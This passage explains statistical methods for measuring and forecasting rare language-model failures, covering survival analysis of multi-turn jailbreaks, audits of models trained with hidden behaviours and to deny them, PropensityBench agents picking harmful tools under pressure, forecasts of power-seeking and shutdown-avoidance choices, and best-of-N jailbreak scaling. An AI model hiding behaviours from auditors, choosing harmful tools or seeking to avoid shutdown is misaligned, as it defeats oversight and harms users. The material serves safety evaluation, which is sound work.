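A longer conversation also gives the model more opportunities to fail. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of adversarial conversations of two to six turns, the advantage over single prompts grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts worked worst, the gain reached 44.8 percentage points at six turns. The study sorts conversations by how many turns a successful attack needed, so the increase comes from comparing different requests, not from following the same conversations over time.

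Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, handles this directly. Let T be the turn at which a conversation first shows the behaviour. The hazard at turn t is the chance of failing at that turn among conversations that haven't failed before:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t).

A conversation survives through turn t if it gets past every turn up to then, so the survival probability is

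S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the hazard is always 0.5%, a test that stops at five turns will find the behaviour in 2.5% of conversations (1 − 0.995^5), while 22% of 50-turn conversations would show it (1 − 0.995^50). *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that if the hazard is at least p at every turn, the chance of a failure within t turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^t.

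The chance of failure rarely stays the same from one turn to the next. *TAF-MED* (2026) examines 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user says they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations.

The three shares put bounds on the hazards, though they aren't hazards themselves because the later ones include conversations that had already failed. Even if all 1,054 conversations that failed at the first turn also failed at the second, 1,467 of the second turn's 2,521 unsafe replies were first failures, so the hazard at the second turn was at least 50%. That leaves at most 343 first failures for the third turn, among 1,479 surviving conversations, so the hazard there was at most 23%. Because the hazard changes this much between turns, extrapolating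 from any one of them would give a poor forecast.

The overall hazard can fall from turn to turn even if no individual conversation becomes safer. Suppose half of all conversations have a hazard of 20% at every turn and the other half can never fail. The overall hazard is 10% at the first turn but only about 2% at the tenth, because most of the vulnerable conversations have already failed. Assuming a constant hazard of 10% would give a forecast of failure in more than 99% of conversations by turn 50, but the true figure can't exceed 50%.

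First-turn results were also an imperfect guide to later ones in *TAF-MED*. Among conversations with a safe first reply, 61.4% became unsafe later. This share ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ranking the models by these later failures instead of by first replies reversed the order of four of the 28 pairs of models.

### Conversations that end early

Some test conversations end before the behaviour appears, because they reach the turn limit, the connection fails or a simulated user stops asking questions. Statisticians call such conversations censored. The tester knows that the behaviour had not appeared by the time the conversation ended, but not whether it would have appeared later.

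The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each conversation for as long as it lasted. At every turn, the tester calculates the hazard by dividing the number of first failures by the number of conversations still running. The tester then multiplies together the survival probabilities for each turn, which are one minus the hazard. The table shows 200 invented conversations with a budget of five turns.

| Turn | Still running | First failures | Stopped without failure | Hazard | Survival so far |
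|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 18 | 1% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 180 | 9 | 21 | 5% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 150 | 15 | 35 | 10% | 84.6% |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 60.9% |

The estimated chance of failure by turn 5 is 100% − 60.9%, or about 39%. Two simpler calculations give very different answers. Dividing the 46 failures by all 200 conversations gives 23%, but this assumes that every conversation that stopped early would have stayed safe. Leaving out the 114 that stopped before turn 5 gives 46 out of 86, or 53%, which is too high because only conversations without a failure were left out.

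The standard error comes from Greenwood's formula:

S(t) × √(sum over turns of d / (n × (n − d))),

where d is the number of failures at a turn and n the number of conversations still running. Here it is about 5 percentage points, giving a 95% range of roughly 29% to 49%. The fifth turn, with only 50 conversations left, accounts for about 70% of the sum under the square root. Testers interested in late turns therefore have to start many more conversations than they expect to finish.

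Kaplan–Meier assumes that conversations stop for reasons unrelated to their risk of failure. If a simulated user gives up after firm refusals, the remaining conversations are those in which the model was already more likely to fail, and the estimate will be too high. If the software tends to crash on long, strange replies, the estimate may be too low. Without the assumption, the data in the table show only that the chance of failure by turn 5 lies between 23% (if none of the 114 conversations that stopped early would have failed) and 80% (if all of them would have).

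If a product's safety filter ends a test conversation and would also end it in real use, the tester should count the conversation as one that ended without the behaviour, because the behaviour can't appear afterwards. Treating the conversation as censored would instead estimate how often the behaviour would appear without the filter.

### Survival studies of language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply these methods, but most count failures much milder than dangerous behaviour. The largest, *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), covers 36,951 turns with nine models. It asked the models factual questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and challenged each of those answers up to eight times, for instance with misleading claims or appeals to expert opinion. It counted the model's first wrong answer as the failure.

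Half of the conversations predicted to be high-risk had failed after 4.1 to 4.6 turns, depending on the statistical model. For those predicted to be low-risk, the corresponding time was about eight turns or more, which is only a lower limit because testing stopped at turn 8. The effect of changes in subject matter varied from turn to turn, which violates a common assumption that a factor always multiplies the hazard by the same amount.

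The hazard was much higher when a question differed abruptly from the one before it. For GPT-4o, it was about 4.7 times as high for each one-unit increase in the measure of change. The challenges came from a set of templates, so a large change may partly indicate that a particularly effective template came next.

More surprisingly, conversations with more total change seemed to last longer. This may be partly circular, because a longer conversation has more turns in which to accumulate change. Comparing conversations at the same turn reduces this problem, but the statistical model that Li, Krishnan and Padman use to confirm the finding summarises each conversation as a whole.

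A warning system was also tested on 140 held-out conversations. In the 88 that failed, it raised an alert before the failure 76% of the time, typically two turns ahead. It also raised false alarms in 19% of the 52 that didn't fail. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct warnings in ordinary traffic, where failures may be thousands of times rarer.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tests models that accept images and text in conversations of up to 10 turns. It counts a failure when a safety score, on a scale from −3 to 3, first falls below 2. Survival, the share of conversations that are still safe, fell below 50% on some test sets for the original models. It stayed higher after additional safety training, and the advantage held at other thresholds. Every conversation without a failure runs to turn 10, so there is no earlier censoring and the Kaplan–Meier estimate equals this share.

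*One Battle After Another* (2025) runs conversations of up to 50 turns, but it measures how well models follow changing instructions. The best models had failed in half their conversations by around turn 15, and the others by around turn 10. These figures would correspond to about a 4.5% and 6.7% chance of failure per turn if that chance were constant, but the share of conversations surviving fell most steeply at turns 4–5 and 11–12. MiniMax-M2 at first performed like GPT-5 but dropped sharply after turn 10, which a 10-turn test would have missed.

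### Certification over a set of conversations

A fixed list of test conversations shows only how the model handles those conversations. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a probability distribution over a huge number of conversations and samples test conversations from it. A set of 100 questions gives about 9 billion possible five-turn sequences in which no question repeats.

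The researchers start with questions related to a harmful goal and link those with similar meanings to form a network. A program then generates sequences of questions, mainly by picking them independently, following links between similar questions, or choosing each new question according to whether the model answered or refused the last. The model replies to the whole sequence, and the conversation counts as a failure if a judge finds that any reply gives away the forbidden information. The researchers use the share of failed conversations to calculate a 95% confidence interval, which they call a certificate, for the probability of failure. For example, 50 failures in 100 conversations give an exact interval of 40% to 60%.

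Each conversation is an independent draw, even when the questions depend on the model's earlier refusals in that conversation, because the questioning program starts every conversation afresh under the same rules. If the program used what it learned in one conversation to choose questions in the next, later conversations would come from a different distribution and the confidence interval would no longer be valid. Testers can therefore use adaptive questioning in a measurement if they reset the program between conversations or count the whole learning process as one attempt.

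For the worst model tested, the lower bound of the interval reached 70%. Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risks, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier had the lowest. The questions came from a public collection of harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and other illegal acts, so the 70% lower bound applies to conversations built from such questions. To calculate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use, we would also need to know how often users question the model this way.

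The certificates also bound only the chance of failure in a randomly drawn conversation, so a model with a low bound may still fail every time on a few sequences. They don't correct for errors by the judge. If researchers calculate many 95% intervals and quote the most extreme, the confidence level for that interval is below 95%.

Wang and colleagues also write that an interval of 40% to 60% implies that at least 40% of the possible sequences can cause a catastrophic reply. This follows only if all sequences are equally likely. When some are more likely than others, far fewer than 40% of the sequences may account for 40% of the probability.

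In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) aim for a worst-case guarantee of a model's safety. If the model is certain to have at least a 95% chance of staying safe at every turn, whatever the attacker does, the lower bound on its chance of staying safe throughout is 0.95^10, or about 60%, for 10 turns and about 8% for 50. They derive tighter bounds by assuming that a conversation seldom moves between subject areas, or that the model usually keeps most of its safety margin from one turn to the next.

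The formal guarantee covers only attackers who change a few characters of a given text (at most five in the main experiments). It doesn't cover attackers who gradually change the meaning of the conversation. Liu and colleagues also tried that kind of attack on six models, and the observed safety stayed above the bound. This is useful evidence about the attack they tried, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to other attacks.

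### Automated investigators

Writing and conducting long test conversations by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use another model to do it. Petri, an automated investigator from Anthropic, turns each short written instruction, called a seed, into a conversation of several turns. A model then scores the transcript for worrying or bizarre behaviour. Bloom, also from Anthropic, takes a description of one behaviour, generates scenarios meant to bring it out and measures how often it appears.

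Rates from such tools apply only to the conversations the tools generate. A 10% rate from Petri would mean that the behaviour appeared in 10% of the conversations that one version of the investigator produced from one set of seeds. New seeds or a more skilful investigator could change the rate even if the model under test stayed the same. Selecting transcripts afterwards distorts the rate further. In one experiment described below, researchers ran Petri with 106 seeds and kept the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. This is reasonable for finding problems, but the share of bad transcripts among those 50 isn't the rate for all 106. Some researchers train investigators with a limit on how improbable their prompts can be, which keeps the search closer to ordinary use.

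Fixed scenarios make comparisons between models easier, but the rates still depend on how the researchers design the pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI agent a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn against the harmful tool. Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, while messages add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Each of the 979 scenarios is combined with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks.

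Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases under pressure. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless name, even though its description and the warnings stayed the same. The safe tool never worked in this experiment. An agent would have much less reason to use the harmful tool in a real deployment where the safe one usually works, so these rates can't predict how often it would do so there. The experiment is better for measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when researchers change one thing at a time.

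### Audits with planted behaviours

When an investigator finds nothing, the behaviour may be absent or the investigator may have missed it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often investigators miss a behaviour known to be present. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour, and confirmed that each model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

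An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Behaviour identified | Behaviour missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | 64.5% |
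| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Chat and the best additional tool | 58.0% | 42.0% |

The best tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Even with this tool and 10 guesses each time, the investigator missed more than two in five planted behaviours.

The average hides large differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, the figures were 37 and 41. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard seeds focus on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so the result is weak evidence of what Petri would find with better-suited seeds. Combining methods may still help, because they miss different things.

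Repeating an audit helps less than the overall success rate suggests. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the behaviour about 89% of the time. But if the investigator finds a behaviour in only 1% of runs, five runs would still miss it 95% of the time. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. With the best tool, it reached 86.6% for one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour. For the models trained on example conversations and then most thoroughly trained against confessing, the tool gave almost no advantage over ordinary chat.

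An investigator can miss a behaviour because it never appeared, or because it appeared and the investigator didn't recognise it. Sheshadri and colleagues found examples of the second problem, in which a tool produced useful evidence but the investigator didn't draw the right conclusion. Better judges could catch such cases without more questioning.

The 64.5% success rate doesn't transfer to naturally occurring behaviours. Researchers planted the behaviours it was measured on, and several show up in ordinary replies, whereas a failure that needs 30 turns of pressure may be much harder to find. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model.

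### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population they can't count in full. They catch and mark some animals, release them, then catch a second sample and see how many are marked. The same calculation applies when two teams independently look for types of failure in a model and count how many both found.

Suppose the first team finds 40 types and the second finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all types, the total is

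40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 types, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the teams had only 12 types in common. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 97 types, with a 95% range of about 65 to 129.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all types are equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Suppose there are 100 types, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. Each team will find 35 on average, and they will share about 18.5, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then 35 × 35 / 18.5, or about 66, well below the true 100. Teams that use the same tools or read the same papers will also share more types than independent teams would, which makes the estimate too low. If the second team deliberately avoids what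 the first has found, the estimate will be too high. In the earlier example, it would be 300 if the teams shared four types instead of 12.

The number of undiscovered types may also be the wrong target. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out in the case of software, 10 defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They prefer to estimate the chance that the next user meets a defect nobody has seen yet. This quantity is called the missing mass, and the usual estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

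number of types seen exactly once / number of observations.

If we remove one observation from the sample, its type still appears among the rest unless it was seen exactly once. Repeating this for every observation gives the fraction whose type appears nowhere else in the sample, and the next observation should be of a new type about that often.

If testers sort 500 failures into types and 15 types occur only once, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is 15/500, or 3%. If those 500 failures came from 20,000 test conversations, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is 15/20,000, or 0.075%. A related method called Chao1 estimates the number of unseen types from the number seen once and the number seen twice. If five types were seen twice, the estimate is 15² / (2 × 5), or about 22 unseen types. This is compatible with the first result because 22 very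 rare types can together account for 3% of failures. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) also describes the Good–Toulmin estimate, which predicts how many new types a further sample of a given size would contain.

The Good–Turing ratio is an upper bound only on average, though Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it an upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the average ratio was slightly above the true missing mass at small sample sizes. In individual samples, however, the ratio was at least as high as the true missing mass only 53% of the time with 25 observations and 57% with 50. A developer who needs a safe limit therefore has to add a margin for error.

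That margin can be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of types. For n independent observations, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true missing mass, with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 23 percentage points for 500 observations and still 1.6 points for 100,000. The actual error will often be smaller, but the guarantee is too weak to establish that only 0.1% of failures are of unknown types.

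The estimate also applies only to the source of the observations. Software engineers already use it for fuzzing, in which one program feeds machine-generated inputs to another. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that an estimate from fuzzing gives the chance that the fuzzer will find something new, while an estimate from ordinary users' reports gives the chance that the next user will. In the same way, 500 failures found by one automated investigator can be used to estimate how much that investigator has left to discover. New types could make up 3% of the further failures it finds but a much larger share of the failures that real users cause.

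Adaptive search can make the estimate too low or too high. If a tester keeps exploiting one weakness, few types will occur only once, so the search will look nearly complete. A tester who moves on after every discovery will see every type exactly once, and the estimate will be 100% however few types remain undiscovered. Shuffling the observations afterwards doesn't correct this because it doesn't make them independent, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about its own grouped samples. Splitting broad types into narrow ones also raises the estimate, because more types then occur only once.

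Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that defects hidden behind a known one don't undermine their method, because only users who reach the first defect could reach the others. This argument is weaker when users look for failures on purpose. Someone who wants a forbidden answer may try a different approach once the developer has blocked the first, so a fix can make a previously rare type of failure common.

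Published work that applies capture–recapture or Good–Turing to types of language model failure is hard to find. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* comes closest, using Good–Turing and Chao1 to estimate how much of a set of outputs repeated sampling has missed, but those outputs are not failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the missing mass in a theoretical argument about facts that appear only once in training data. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Going from 1,000 failures to 10,000 would then reveal about as many new types as going from 100 to 1,000. The paper gives total counts but notes that the direct test, drawing smaller samples from one set of failures and counting the types in each, is still missing.

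## Forecasting from a small test to a large number of queries

A model may answer every query in a small test safely and still fail after release, because users will send it far more queries. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such failures. They use a few hundred queries that all appear safe to try to predict the worst-query risk among 100,000, meaning the highest elicitation probability in the larger set. Some test queries come closer to failure than others, and the researchers use the pattern among the closest ones to estimate how much closer a larger set will come.

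### Fitting a line to the highest scores

The method has five steps.

1. The tester draws queries at random from the population that the forecast covers and estimates the elicitation probability, p, of each.
2. The tester converts each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. The tester ranks the scores and assigns each a survival probability, which is the share of queries expected to score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the next.
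4. The tester plots the logarithm of the survival probability, S, against the score for the ten highest scores and fits a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. For n queries, the tester extends the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and converts this score back to a probability. (The paper prints log n − b, apparently by mistake.)

The score always rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extending the line can never give a probability above 1.

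This invented example uses two points instead of ten. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. From the first point to the second, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 3/4 of its earlier value. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries also multiplies −log p by 3/4.

| Share of queries at or above this level | −log p | Score | p |
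|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.0056 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |

The riskiest query in a test of 1,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 1,000 replies. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest is forecast to produce it about once in 50 replies. If the tester had assumed that the probability p itself would keep growing tenfold with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast would have reached 1 at a million queries and an impossible 10 at ten million.

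Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

### Why the line may be straight

The average of many random draws tends to follow a bell curve, even if the individual draws don't. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the highest of many draws. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution approaches one of three shapes, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull.

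With a Gumbel shape, raising the score threshold by a fixed amount always divides the share of queries above it by the same factor. In the example, each increase of 0.29 divides the share by ten. The logarithm of the share therefore falls by the same amount each time, so plotting it against the threshold gives a straight line.

The formula for the Gumbel distribution leads to the same result. Its survival probability at a score x is

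S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β),

μ sets the location of the distribution and β sets its spread. For high scores ε is very small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is then almost equal to ε. Therefore

log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β,

which is a straight line with slope −1/β.

The theory doesn't guarantee that a language model's scores have this shape. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls as a power law in computation. Looking for the worst of many queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect −log p for the worst query to fall in a similar way. The analogy makes the line worth trying but doesn't prove that it holds. If high scores are more common than a Gumbel tail implies, the forecast will be too low, and if the scores have a firm upper limit, it will eventually be too high.

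### Tests on harmful instructions

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, which had not been trained as assistants. Another Claude model, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

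Measuring every elicitation probability by sampling replies would have taken a lot of computation, so most of the tests used proxies for harm. One proxy was the probability that the model would write a particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. Another was the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. The first proxy misses replies that give the same information in other words, and the second applies only if an attacker can start the model's reply for it.

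For comparison, the researchers also tried a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast quantity | Average error, line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
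| Behaviour frequency (share of queries above a threshold) | 0.8 (a factor of 6) | 3.7 (a factor of 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk (chance of at least one bad reply), from 1,000 queries | 1.3 (a factor of 20) | 2.5 (a factor of 330) |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the 28% of forecasts outside that range must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so most of these misses involved tiny probabilities. A forecast of one in a billion instead of one in a million is off by three powers of ten, but it may not change a developer's decision.

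Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated in 34% of cases and the log-normal model in 72%. Jones and colleagues expect an unbiased method to underestimate 50% of the time, but the right figure for this forecast is about 63%, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds the level that one query in n exceeds on average. The line's forecasts are therefore more cautious than the comparison with 50% suggests.

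A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled 100 replies, and sometimes 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted the share that contained the key word. The forecast of worst-query risk was off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the larger set would be no worse than the test gave an error of a factor of 3. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test but above it in the larger set, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases. That figure does not count false alarms, in which the forecast exceeded 0.5 but the actual probability did not. The key word can also appear in a harmless reply, such as a warning.

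Sampling at this scale takes a lot of compute, but only the ten highest scores affect the fitted line. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers could stop sampling early from queries unlikely to score in the top ten.

### Power-seeking actions and red-teaming

The method can also forecast behaviour that nobody is trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular product) for assistants in sales, medicine, education and other fields. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Each question had one misaligned option, and they used the model's probability of choosing it as the elicitation probability.

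The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. When no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the log-normal model. The two methods did about equally well on averages over sets of ten questions. An AI model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

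In another experiment, the researchers used the forecasts to plan red-teaming (adversarial testing). A tester with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many queries or a better, more expensive model write fewer. The forecast used a small sample of each model's queries to predict which choice would produce the query with the higher elicitation probability. It was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was correct more often. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

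### Where the forecast can fail

The line describes only the kinds of query that the test contains. As an invented example, suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to an unusual kind with an elicitation probability of 0.5. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of this kind, but 100,000 queries will contain about five. If the other queries follow the earlier example, the forecast will be 0.02 and the true worst-query risk will be at least 0.5. Drawing the test queries at random from the same distribution as the larger set doesn't prevent this error.

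Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found large forecasting errors with real prompts. Using WildChat prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050. The researchers chose that case to illustrate a large error, but the second set was only about eight times the size of the first.

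They divide the forecast error into three parts. Chance variation in the top scores tends to make a ten-point forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only a small share of forecasts were underestimates. A curved tail can push the forecast in either direction, and a rare kind of query missing from the test makes the forecast too low. Assigning survival probabilities differently can remove the average bias that chance variation causes, but it can't remove the variation itself.

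A forecast based only on common queries cannot succeed if those queries carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large pool of queries into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and fine-tune the model so that a line fitted to the test results predicts the deployment results. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The model could still behave unexpectedly on a kind of query missing from the whole training pool.

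Even with a representative test, a forecast from so few points is sensitive to chance. If chance had raised the measured 1-in-1,000 probability in the worked example from 0.001 to 0.002, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have risen from 0.02 to 0.06. A measured value of 0.0005 would have lowered it to about 0.006. Fitting ten points evens out some of this variation, but they are still the top ten scores from a single sample.

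Such errors grow as forecasts extend further beyond the size of the test. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude and suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and the same variation in the worked example would then give forecasts from 0.09 to 0.56.

The forecast also assumes that the query distribution stays the same after release. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past traffic or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in use. But attackers adapt to the model's refusals, so next month's queries may not resemble last month's. The simulated attackers in the experiments didn't adapt in this way.

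Sustained questioning makes the problem worse because each later query depends on the model's earlier replies. A tester could treat an opening message and a fixed questioning program together as a single "query". Its elicitation probability would be the share of repeated conversations in which the behaviour appears, and the forecast would apply only to that program.

### Forecasts from judged replies

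Angell and colleagues address the use of proxies. They estimate the probability that a judge will find a reply harmful, by sampling from a less safe version of the model and reweighting the results. They then use these estimates to forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries will have an elicitation probability above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold, that chance is

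1 − F(τ)^n.

The researchers tested this on 7,725 reworded requests (25 versions of each original). They used a random 30% to forecast the risk for the other 70%, and report that the forecasts closely matched the measured risk at different thresholds.

This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. Angell and colleagues used the observed distribution directly, without fitting a line through its highest values, and the larger set was only just over twice the size of the smaller one. A random split would also put rewordings of almost every request in both sets, so the "new" queries would closely resemble those in the test. The result supports using judged replies in a forecast, but the experiment didn't test extrapolation to rarer queries.

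Without a fitted line, the formula can't forecast a level of risk that the test never reached. If none of about 2,300 test queries exceeds the threshold, the formula gives a zero chance that any new query will, however many are sent. By the rule of three, up to 0.13% of queries could still exceed it. At that rate, a set of 5,400 queries would almost certainly contain at least one such query.

A forecast based only on the original wordings would have missed much of the risk. For each of 100 sampled requests, the researchers drew 100 new replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% when they were reworded.

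### Power laws in repeated attempts

A determined user can also send the same request many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet studies of maths problems and jailbreaks found that, across many tasks, the share with no success so far falls much more slowly. It roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor.

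*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that both patterns can hold at once. Easy requests succeed early, so the remaining requests get harder on average as the attempts continue. If the success probabilities of different requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. For a single request with a success probability of 0.5, the chance of nine failures in a row is only 0.2%.

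More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the share of requests without a success after k attempts falls as k^−b when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The reverse is also true under mild conditions. A small b means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the share of requests that have never succeeded.

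This explains an exception in the jailbreak data. For Llama 3 8B, the share of prompts without a successful jailbreak fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of extremely hard prompts to slow the fall.

The worst-query forecast depends on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, while the success rate after many attempts depends on the requests with the lowest probabilities. A test that measures one group well may give little information about the other.

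### Forecasting success after many attempts

The simplest way to forecast success over repeated attempts is to fit a straight line to the success rates on a logarithmic graph. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much more precise than others. A power law may also appear only after many attempts, in which case a line fitted to the early points will have the wrong slope.

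Another method fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities across requests. The fit uses the number of successes and attempts for each request, so it accounts for the uncertainty in small counts. It also lets testers make more attempts on the hardest requests, which matter most for the forecast. In simulations, this allocation helped most when a few very hard requests were mixed with many easy ones.

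Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a similar model to extend a measured rate. If a share A(n) of requests succeeds at least once in n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from the fitted beta distribution and has the same role as b in the power law. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3 (invented figures). The 40% without a success then shrink to about 20% after 1,000 attempts and 10% after 10,000, so the forecast success rates are 80% and 90%.

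The researchers made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and used the results to forecast the success rate for 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.7 percentage points and the largest was 6.1. A simpler method, which assumes each request's observed success rate is its true one, was off by 12.0 points on average. Under that assumption, a request that failed all 100 attempts can never succeed, although by the rule of three its success probability could still be as high as 3%.

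More attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In one comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that succeeded less often on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

The beta distribution doesn't suit every dataset. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the approach to another set of attacks, in which some requests succeeded almost every time and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. A single beta distribution couldn't describe both groups, so the paper added a share of requests with a success probability of exactly zero. This has a large effect on long-range forecasts, because the total success rate levels off below 100% if some requests can never succeed, but keeps rising towards 100% under a beta distribution alone. With only 100 attempts per request, testers can't distinguish a probability of zero from a probability of 1 in 10,000.

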